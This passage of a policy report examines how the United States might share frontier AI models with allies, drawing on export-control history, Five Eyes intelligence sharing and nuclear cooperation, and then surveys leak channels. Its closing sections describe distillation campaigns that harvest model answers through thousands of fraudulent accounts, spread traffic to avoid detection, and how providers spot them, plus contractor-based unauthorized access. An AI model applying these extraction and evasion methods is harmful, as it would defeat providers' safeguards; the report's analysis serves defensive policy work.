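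The Commerce Department withdrew the draft. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts that in March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told the industry that the United States would not implement the controls and would try to get them deleted. But deleting a control required the same consensus as adding one, and the other members did not agree to the deletion that December.

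The Wassenaar Arrangement's members agreed on exemptions a year later. Its *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists* records new notes on "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response." The first covers finding a flaw and reporting it to whoever can fix it, and the second covers exchanging information about an attack with those dealing with it. CyberScoop reported that researchers doing this work would no longer have to worry about needing a license to share their tools abroad. Katie Moussouris, who would read Amazon's report on Fable nine years later, was one of the experts who worked on the new wording.

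The United States adopted the controls almost eight years after the listing, in BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021), with a license exception for many cybersecurity exports.

### Models that find and fix flaws

The same problem is harder to solve for Mythos. A network-testing tool has a narrow purpose that its maker can describe to a regulator. A general-purpose model can find a flaw, write a patch for it and write an attack that uses it, all in one conversation. Because attackers and defenders use the same model, a technical definition can't cover attackers' use without also covering defenders' use.

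The 2017 exemptions avoid this problem because they depend on what people do with a flaw and whom they tell. Regulators could likewise waive the license requirement for people who use a model to find flaws in order to report them to those who can fix them. A provider could partly check this for a hosted model, but not for a private copy of the weights.

The exemptions also suggest a way to help allies that cannot get the model. If an American utility uses Mythos to find a flaw in software made in Germany, it can report the flaw to the developer, and the fix will benefit every user. This is a poor substitute for access if the flaw is in code that only a German hospital uses, because American partners are unlikely to look there.

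One of Google's objections to the 2015 draft also applied to the June 2026 directive, which restricted what a company could share with its own foreign engineers. Defenders had two months to object to the 2015 draft, which never took effect, but they had no chance to comment on the 2026 directive.

### Matching controls and License Exception IEC

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it has used Wassenaar's consensus rule to block additions to the lists. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reports that a growing number of states responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. By September 2024, Canada, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain had announced such controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Advanced Tech Controls, Including for Quantum Chips* (2024). The European Commission (2025) cited Russia's behavior when it proposed adding such items to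 the EU's common list, which would give all 27 member states the same controls.

Since 2011, the United States has waived some export licenses for friendly countries under License Exception STA (Strategic Trade Authorization). Countries in group A:5, which includes most NATO members, Japan, South Korea and India, can receive a wide range of dual-use items. Those in group A:6, which includes Israel, Singapore and Taiwan, can receive fewer. Buyers must first sign a statement accepting limits on what they do with the items. These groups do not match the tiers of the AI diffusion rule, which favored Taiwan and capped exports to Poland, whereas STA gives Poland broader access than Taiwan.

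In September 2024, BIS began requiring a license to send certain items to any country, including allies: quantum computers, some advanced chipmaking equipment and technology, and machines that print metal parts (BIS 2024). It also created License Exception IEC (Implemented Export Controls), which let a country that adopted an equivalent control on one of these items receive it without a license and trade it with other countries that had done the same. BIS publishes a table of which countries qualify for which items. It barred exporters from using STA for these items, so exports to even an A:5 country needed a license unless that country had matched the control.

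An ally that did not match a control could still get the controlled items under license. BIS's default was to approve licenses for a group of allied countries and refuse them for rivals such as China. *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (Barker, 2024) describes the favored group as Wassenaar's members except Russia and a few others. Matching a control therefore spared an ally the paperwork and delay of licensing.

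BIS also generally let foreign employees who already had access to the technology keep it. New employees from friendly countries needed no deemed export license for most of the items. For quantum technology, BIS issued a general license that covered even many employees from rival countries, because the field depends on foreign experts.

| | CoCom | Wassenaar | STA | IEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | 15 Western suppliers | 42 states, including Russia | Two groups of countries chosen by BIS | Countries that match US controls, item by item |
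| Who can add an item | All members together | All members together | BIS | BIS, after talks with partners |
| Can one member veto another's sale? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does belonging bring US goods without a license? | No | No | Yes, for many items | Yes, for matched items |

Gibson Dunn's *US Deploys New Playbook for Plurilateral Export Controls* (2024) describes IEC as a way to build agreements among like-minded countries when Wassenaar could not reach consensus. In *Qualms About Quantum*, ArentFox Schiff was "unsurprised" that the first countries to qualify were Australia, Japan and close Western European allies.

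A Bureau of Industry and Security official called IEC "a new license exception for trusted partners" in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024). The conditions for IEC were published, so a country could check whether it had qualified. When Washington began choosing trusted partners for Mythos two years later, it did so in private. IEC also required a country to match American controls only on the items it wanted, whereas the AUKUS exemption required Britain and Australia to change their export control systems more broadly.

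IEC could in principle cover model weights. If BIS required a license to export them, allies that imposed the same control could exchange them without one. But BIS no longer lists weights, so allies have no U.S. control to match. A waiver would also not oblige Anthropic to give anyone a copy, and it would do little for an ally that wanted only hosted access unless the government treated that access as an export.

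### Too slow or too small?

The German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, argues in *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* that bodies like Wassenaar cannot keep up with AI, because they have many members, need consensus and update their lists slowly. It wants a coalition of like-minded suppliers instead.

The record supports the complaint. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions changes to controls on lasers, cameras and parachutes, but nothing on AI models. Anthropic released four versions of Mythos between that meeting and the next, which was planned for December 2026. Consensus also makes mistakes slow to correct. In the intrusion-software episode, members took four years to fix wording that defenders had opposed as soon as they saw the American draft.

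No smaller group of countries has adopted shared controls on AI models. The German Marshall Fund found that allies have no shared framework like the one the United States has built for itself. In November 2026, BIS used an American rule to restrict rented chips and listed import restrictions among the possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

A small group can act faster, but other countries may see it as a cartel. Wassenaar is open on a "non-discriminatory basis" to any country that meets its criteria, and its members vote on the controls they apply. A country outside a small coalition would face rules it had no part in making. Under IEC, even the members adopt a standard, and BIS judges whether they meet it.

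A small group may also leave out important suppliers. Casey (2023) explains in *Export Controls—International Coordination* that Congress wants allies to coordinate export controls partly so that buyers cannot get the same goods elsewhere. CoCom had this problem with Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the goods on its lists but did not join. For chips, the important suppliers are mostly American allies. Sojun Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that Washington cannot slow China much without the countries that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment, and that it should offset the uneven costs to their economies. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, some Japanese officials and executives worried about losing Chinese customers.

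China is the key AI model supplier outside Wassenaar, and it would also be outside any coalition of American allies. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, so neither group could keep that level of ability from a buyer willing to use a Chinese model. A coalition could still withhold models well ahead of China's, such as Mythos, for as long as the lead lasted. But a body that revises its control lists once a year could easily fail to list such a model before the lead ended.

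## How do intelligence and nuclear partners share secrets?

In March 1946 the United States agreed to share nearly all its signals intelligence with Britain. That August it banned the sharing of nuclear weapons secrets with any country, including Britain. The intelligence agreement is still in force and now covers five countries, known as the Five Eyes. Britain did not get access to the nuclear secrets until 1958, by which time it had built its own bombs. Both partnerships eventually gave an ally a lasting arrangement for receiving American secrets, which no export control group offered.

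### The 1946 agreement

American and British codebreakers shared signals intelligence, which is information from intercepted communications, during the Second World War. On March 5, 1946, the two countries signed a secret agreement, now called UKUSA, to continue sharing it. They published the text in 2010.

UKUSA treats results and methods differently. Each side gives the other all its intercepts, decrypted messages and translations, and can exclude something only if the other agrees. They also share methods by default, such as a technique for breaking a cipher, but either side can withhold a method if it tells the other and gives some idea of the method's importance. A partner therefore knows roughly what it is missing, an assurance that allies don't have about unreleased American AI models.

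Each side needed the other's consent to work with a third country on signals intelligence or to give the intelligence to anyone who would use it commercially.

Under the 1946 text, Britain's dominions did not count as third countries. Canada made its own agreement with the United States in 1949, and by 1956 a revised UKUSA agreement named Canada, Australia and New Zealand as partners. No country has joined since. The partners divide the work, and each gets access partly in return for what it contributes. Australia, for example, hosts an important American satellite ground station at Pine Gap.

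### Markings and originator control

Suppose an NSA analyst learns from an intercepted call that hackers plan to attack the port of Rotterdam. The analyst writes a report and marks each paragraph to show who may read it.

| Marking | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NOFORN | No foreigners, including Five Eyes partners |
| REL TO USA, GBR | Americans and Britons only |
| REL TO USA, FVEY | All Five Eyes countries |
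| ORCON | Readers must ask the originator before passing it on or quoting it |

The Dutch are not in the Five Eyes, so the analyst may add a "tear line" and, below it, a shorter version that gives the warning but not its source. The United States can send the Dutch that version, so the port gets the information it needs without the NSA revealing whose phone it is tapping.

A British officer who receives the full report can't forward it to the Dutch without American consent. This is originator control, the rule that whoever supplied a secret must agree before a recipient passes it on. It works much like the retransfer rules for arms.

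Originator control can conflict with the recipient's own laws. Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay, went to court in London over what British officials knew about his treatment. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered the government to publish seven paragraphs summarizing American intelligence on his treatment, despite the foreign secretary's objection that this would breach originator control and endanger future sharing. In 2013 Parliament let judges in civil cases hear such material in secret. An AI regime with originator control could leave an allied government unable to explain to its own courts why a hospital had lost access to a model.

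### The outer circles

Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, describe wider groups with less access. The "Nine Eyes" adds Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A group of 14 adds Belgium, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden. The NSA calls its four closest partners "second parties" and about 30 other countries "third parties." It works with third parties on particular subjects, such as terrorism, under separate deals.

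A country's rank also affects whether the NSA spies on it. According to one leaked document, the agency often targeted the communications of third parties. Germany asked for a no-spying agreement after reports that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, but Washington refused.

### When partners stop sharing

In early 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by an American destroyer because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States cut military intelligence to New Zealand and, the following year, suspended its commitment to defend the country. Under originator control, Australia could not forward the American reports it still received without American permission, which made the cut harder to get around.

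However, New Zealand stayed in the Five Eyes. The journalist Nicky Hager argued in *Secret Power* (1996) that the exchange of signals intelligence continued largely intact. American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks date the full restoration of intelligence ties to 2009, even though New Zealand never lifted its nuclear ban.

Ukraine had much less protection. In early March 2025, days after President Trump quarreled with President Volodymyr Zelensky at the White House, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. Sharing resumed on March 11, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. During the pause, fifteen months before the Fable shutdown, Washington also cut off Ukraine's access to a commercial company's service. The satellite company Maxar disabled Ukrainian accounts in a US government program that supplied its images.

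Allies can also withhold intelligence from Washington. For years, Britain had helped the US Coast Guard find boats suspected of smuggling drugs in the Caribbean. In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence on these boats after the American military began destroying them, because British officials thought the strikes were illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false, and the British government declined to comment. In October 2025, the heads of the Dutch intelligence services had said publicly that they sometimes withheld information from the Americans.

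These disputes all began over policy, not leaks, so good security would not have protected the recipient. It probably helped New Zealand that its partners wanted its intelligence too. An ally that only buys access to an American model has nothing similar to withhold.

### How Britain lost its nuclear access

British scientists concluded in 1941 that an atomic bomb was practical and shared their findings with the Americans. Washington proposed a joint project that autumn, but Britain, which was ahead at the time, responded coolly. By early 1943 the Americans had overtaken the British and were restricting what they shared.

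Prime Minister Winston Churchill persuaded President Franklin Roosevelt to restore the exchange, and they signed the Quebec Agreement in August 1943. Neither country would use the bomb against a third country, or share information about it with one, without the other's consent. British scientists then joined the American project, including its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. In 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue full collaboration after the war.

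Roosevelt and Churchill had kept these promises secret, even from Congress. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, barred sharing information on making atomic weapons with any foreign country. Congress was also worried about spies. Earlier that year, Britain had arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the wartime project in Canada and passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

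In January 1947, a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. Britain tested its first one off the Australian coast on October 3, 1952.

Talks on restoring fuller exchange had collapsed in 1950, when Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs. He had gone to Los Alamos with the British team and given the Soviets details of the bomb's design. In 1954 Congress allowed limited sharing, mainly of information allies needed to plan for using nuclear weapons. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and later that month President Dwight Eisenhower promised Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that he would ask Congress to change the law. Two weeks later, Britain carried out its first fully successful test of a hydrogen bomb.

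Congress amended the law in mid-1958, and the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on July 3. They could now exchange weapon designs, and Britain could buy an American submarine reactor. A 1959 amendment also allowed transfers of nuclear material and weapon parts. The agreement remains in force, and in 2024 the two governments removed the need to renew its transfer provisions every ten years.

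### Did Britain's bomb win back its access?

According to a popular reading of this history, excluding Britain drove it to build a bomb, and its success led the United States to resume sharing secrets. The 1958 amendment supports the second claim. It allowed the United States to help improve an ally's weapon designs only if the ally had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Congress explained that theoretical knowledge or a few test explosions would not be enough, and that the ally needed its own laboratories, factories and trained staff. Britain was the only ally that met this standard.

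The McMahon Act, which shut Britain out of American nuclear secrets, probably made the British bomb slower and more expensive to build, but Britain would quite likely have built one anyway. In December 1945, eight months before the Act, British ministers had already approved a reactor to make plutonium. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British program, described the wish for a bomb as "almost instinctive" in leaders who thought a great power should have every major new weapon. The Act also shut out Canada, which had taken part in the wartime project too but never built a bomb.

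A successful test did not guarantee access either. France tested a bomb in 1960 and got no comparable agreement, although the United States secretly gave the French weapons program some help from the 1970s. Britain had other advantages in 1958, including American bomber bases on its soil and a prime minister who was close to Eisenhower. Sputnik had also made Congress more willing to pool Western science.

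If Washington applied a "substantial progress" test to AI, it would help only the few allies with strong developers of their own. Frontier models improve so quickly that even those allies could stop qualifying. A model that seemed advanced in January might look ordinary by December, while Britain's hydrogen bomb was still evidence of an advanced weapons program five years later.

### What carries over to AI?

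The most useful feature of UKUSA for an AI regime is that partners share by default, unless someone has a reason to withhold, and tell each other when they withhold something. If the United States promised to tell close allies whenever it delayed or restricted a model, they could plan for the delay or restriction, though the promise would not entitle them to the model.

Originator control also has an AI equivalent. A supplier could forbid an approved ministry from sharing its login with a contractor. With hosted access, the supplier could also check the logs, whereas intelligence agencies mostly have to trust each other to follow the rules.

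Other parts of the system don't transfer well to frontier AI. Intelligence agencies mostly share with officials who have security clearances, and the 1946 agreement restricted commercial use. Anthropic and OpenAI make models to sell, and the allied organizations that most need them for defense include banks, hospitals and software companies. Few employees at these organizations have clearances, and clearing them all would take years.

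The markings also depend on an analyst reading a finished report before releasing it. A model writes its answers on request, so they can't be marked in advance. The supplier has to control who uses the model, what safeguards apply, or each answer as it appears.

A flaw that a model finds is much more like an intelligence report. Someone can write it down, mark it and send it to the countries that need it, with a tear line if the method is sensitive. The Five Eyes system is therefore better suited to sharing a model's findings than to sharing the model.

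### The Five Eyes and AI in 2026

In April, OpenAI briefed officials from all the Five Eyes countries in Washington, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *OpenAI Reportedly Pitched Five Eyes Officials on a Two-Track AI Access Model*, which relays an Axios story. The company reportedly demonstrated a cybersecurity model and proposed two access tracks, with a safeguarded version for the public and a more permissive one for vetted governments and infrastructure operators. The account relies on anonymous sources, but OpenAI's later restrictions on GPT-5.5-Cyber followed a similar pattern.

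On June 22 the heads of the five countries' cyber agencies warned in a joint statement, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), that frontier models would transform both attack and defense within months. They told business leaders to install security updates faster, deal with unsupported systems and use AI in their own defenses. The advice was sensible but awkwardly timed, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still offline after the June 12 shutdown. The agencies called their partnership "deep and transparent" but did not mention how allied defenders could get the best models.

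CyberScoop noted that the agencies did not specifically cite secret sources for their forecast. Officials told Axios that Chinese and Japanese models had improved faster than intelligence agencies expected, which helped explain the urgency. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* cites Fugu Ultra, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, which switches between publicly available models. Sakana says Fugu Ultra can match Mythos and advertises it as free of export-control risk. Part of what alarmed the Five Eyes therefore came from Japan, a US ally outside the group, where a company had designed a product to keep working after an American cutoff.

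The five countries' home affairs and security ministers met in Sydney on August 25 and 26. Tony Burke, the Australian minister who hosted them, said afterward that attackers now needed about 10 hours to exploit a newly found vulnerability, down from two and a half years (Burke (2026), in *TRANSCRIPT*). On that estimate, a defender who waits weeks for access to a model may get it too late.

The communiqué from the Five Country Ministerial (2026) comes closest to a shared promise of access. The ministers committed to deeper collaboration with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models," to support secure innovation and strengthen cybersecurity. They also discussed which model characteristics might call for more government scrutiny, and shared lessons from exercises in which officials rehearse an AI crisis.

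The communiqué's wording commits nobody to much. It doesn't specify who would get access, what counts as "timely" or what happens if the US government objects. It describes access as part of working with industry, so it isn't clearly a promise by the United States to the other four countries. The Commerce Department, which had imposed the June controls, is not an interior or security ministry and was not a party to the communiqué.

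Within weeks of the ministers' commitment, Mythos 5.1 had gone only to American organizations, and the White House had asked to review new models before Britain did. Either the ministers had a different kind of access in mind, or their commitment did not bind the officials who made those decisions.

The Five Country Ministerial (2024) had already included a section on AI's national security risks in its communiqué. The 2026 meeting added a sentence on access to models, and any later Five Eyes agreement could build on it.

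### Who hears about the flaws that AI finds?

In December 2026, discoveries about encryption showed how the Five Eyes handle a secret that begins in a private company. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some current encryption systems, which scramble data so that only the intended recipient can read it. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The agency didn't say what the discoveries were.

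Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the next day that his agency had already learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He confirmed that it was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA," which is the kind of answer originator control requires. The prime minister's office also endorsed the NSA's assessment, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

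The rest of Europe seems to have known less. Officials there had to assess the risk and reassure the public with little reliable information, according to a Politico story relayed by Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026). Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, wondered whether anyone in Europe would see the algorithms and expected the most important information to arrive late. But Germany's cyber agency joined the American and British ones in saying there was no immediate threat, according to Times of Suriname's *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats*. It may have received a private briefing or trusted the American statement.

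So the old ranking seems to have held, with a Five Eyes partner hearing through secret channels and others learning mostly from the news. But it isn't known how much detail Britain received, or when. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been discussing their progress with the US government since the summer. If the NSA told Britain only shortly before the announcement, Britain lost months in which it could have begun replacing vulnerable systems.

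The company that makes a discovery also affects who hears about it. Two days before the agencies' warning, Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack on a kind of post-quantum encryption, after giving outside cryptographers and the US government an early look. But the companies chose secrecy for the discoveries behind the NSA's warning, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods.

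There is a good case for that secrecy. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the research and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Each additional government that receives the details could leak them. Allies can also start replacing old encryption without knowing exactly how an attack on it works.

But they have to trust the NSA's account of the danger, and the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. Allies have been misled about encryption before. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments, including some NATO members. This warning seems sincere, because in December the NSA publicly advised switching to stronger encryption, which would make its own spying harder. But *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus*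 (Clark and Roussi, 2026) describes European officials and researchers who still fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge their security.

Reports disagree about whether Washington stopped the research. VandeHei wrote that the administration had asked the companies to pause and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, cited a Reuters report that all three companies had paused work. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

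The NSA was also considering rules that could require security clearances for future sensitive cryptography research and give the government a first look at findings. Clearances normally require American citizenship, so a Canadian or British researcher at Anthropic could be excluded from a project that their own government was hearing about through the Five Eyes. Another option, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, would limit commercial AI users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. A cryptographer in Belgium might then be unable to use an American model to check whether the NSA's warning was right.

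## How could an ally's access reach a rival?

Suppose the United States lets a Belgian power company use Mythos. Chinese intelligence might steal the company's login, bribe one of its employees or work through a contractor, and could then use the model until someone noticed. If the company held its own copy of the weights, a single theft would give China the model permanently.

Export control officials call this diversion, when a controlled item or capability moves from an approved recipient to an unapproved one. Allied companies have been the source before, as when Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg equipped a Soviet shipyard. Most publicly known losses involving AI models, however, began with American companies or their ordinary customers.

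### Six channels

| Channel | Access at risk | What can reveal it | Can the supplier undo the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Copies of the weights, including those in guarded facilities | Unusual transfers of data | No |
| Resold or shared accounts | Any hosted model | Identity checks and logs | It can close the account, but the user keeps the answers |
| Distillation | Any hosted model | Similar requests from many accounts | It can block further requests, but can't recall a model already trained |
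| Insiders and foreign staff | Weights and training methods above all | Staff vetting and access records | Only for logins |
| Subcontractors | Restricted and unreleased hosted models | Audits of the contractor | Mostly, if the weights stayed with the provider |
| Rented computing in third countries | Copied weights, which need chips to run | Data centers' checks on their customers | It can get the rental ended, but the renter keeps the model |

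An ally with only hosted access doesn't hold the model's weights, and its engineers don't learn how the developer trained the model. Most insiders who could steal the weights or training methods work for the developer. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Limits on allied access would not have prevented the alleged theft.

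In the first known leak of Mythos, a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor, according to Fortune (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. When Bloomberg published the story two weeks later, they had been using the model regularly and could demonstrate it live. The Next Web reports that Anthropic was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond one vendor's systems. Anthropic's security requirements for its partners could not have stopped this group, because it got in through one of Anthropic's own vendors.

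### How distillation works

To distill a model, a developer sends it many prompts, keeps the good answers and trains a second model on them. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a typical project. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used a smaller OpenAI model to translate them. They then further trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

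The stronger model can also grade answers, and a model in training can use those grades to learn by trial and error which answers score well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide.

Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. Anthropic and its competitors routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. American companies object when a competitor distills their models without permission, especially through fake accounts.

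### Evidence from the companies

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but in February 2026 it reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a letter dated June 10 and seen by Reuters, Anthropic attributed an even larger campaign to operators linked to Alibaba.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Disclosed |
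|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | June |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | February |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | February |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | February |

Anthropic traced the February campaigns through internet addresses and data attached to the requests. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen some of the same users on their own platforms. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

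This is good evidence of who was behind the exchanges, although Anthropic published its totals and methods without the underlying records. How much each company gained is less clear. DeepSeek accounted for 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total. But the Shanghai project used fewer than 11,000 examples, so 150,000 could be plenty for teaching a model a few specific skills.

The figures also show why distillation is hard to spot. The Alibaba campaign made 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts in 45 days, from April 22 to June 5. That averages about 26 a day per account, which a busy programmer could easily match. Anthropic therefore looks for groups of accounts that send similar requests about the same narrow skill. A rival that took over a few accounts at an approved allied company would have trouble collecting millions of answers unnoticed, because the supplier would know roughly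 how much that company should be using the model.

Other developers have reported the same problem. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to evade its defenses, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). Just Security notes that Google documented similar attempts against its Gemini models.

### The September advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, made the accusation official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness." The agencies called distillation the core of these companies'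 development strategy and said it made training a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, months before either of them existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

The agencies also said that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released on July 16. By then Fable had been on public sale for less than three weeks, from June 9 to 12 and again from July 1, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only late in K3's training unless it had earlier access. If the agencies are right, Moonshot copied a product that anyone in a supported country could buy. Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos, which allies were still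 waiting for.

### China's reply and the dispute over causes

At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. China's Ministry of Commerce has flatly rejected the claim that Chinese companies distilled American models, while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

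The denial is hard to believe, because Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for Qwen models in an April 2025 paper. The defense that everyone does it is stronger, because the law is unclear. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that neither country's law clearly defines distillation in a usable way. In June, export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation at scale, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune. Even the White House defends the technique in general. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, distinguished "legitimate" distillation from covert copying on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

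Sources differ on how much distillation explains China's progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Test scores don't settle how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, compares the best models of both countries on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The American lead shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 158. Much of the narrowing took place before late 2024, the earliest date the agencies give for the distillation campaigns, and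 the lead grew again while the campaigns were going on. This timing fits poorly with distillation as the main cause of the narrowing. But the lead might have grown more without distillation, and earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed. SCSP warns that the scores can't show how much of China's progress came from its own engineering and how much from copying.

Kratsios has also argued that distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at blocking distillation. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

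### Smuggled and rented chips

A rival that stole a model's weights would still need chips to run them. Smugglers have moved a great many advanced chips into China, so stolen weights would be more useful there than if export controls had kept those chips out.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the total computing power of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first method added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave about 530,000 H100 equivalents through the end of 2025. The second multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That central estimate is about a third of China's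 computing power and 13 times what the AI diffusion rule would have allowed a capped country through 2027.

Most of the uncertainty concerns how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had caught about a quarter of it, but allowed that the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. These estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. Some of CNAS's evidence came from 132 online listings, whose stock figures CNAS (2025) described as patchy and likely unreliable.

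Trade records offer a partial check on these estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but the gap is consistent with smuggling on the estimated scale. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together they were worth only $13.4 million, but the group said its findings almost certainly understated the total.

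Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models there and take them home (Fortune, 2025). Such rentals were generally legal, and in February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for buyers who could not import chips. In August 2026, BIS was still only listing the countries where these rentals happened, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips it cannot*. The November 2026 rule restricts the largest rentals. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total, including chips used remotely, at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). A supplier should therefore assume that China could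 run any model weights it stole.

### The odds of a leak

Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing in June 2026. Suppose each has a 1% chance of a leak in any year, and that a leak at one has no bearing on the others. The chance that a given organization gets through the year safely is 0.99, and the chance that all 150 do is 0.99 multiplied by itself 150 times, or about 22%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

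1 − 0.99^150 ≈ 78%.

If better security cut each organization's risk to 0.1%, the result would be about 14%, and 53% over five years. Nobody knows the true rate, and these figures show only how fast small risks add up.

The assumption that leaks are independent is doubtful. Many organizations use the same software and contractors, so one flaw could expose dozens at once. If all 150 always failed together, the chance of any leak in a year would be only 1%, but that leak would affect all of them.

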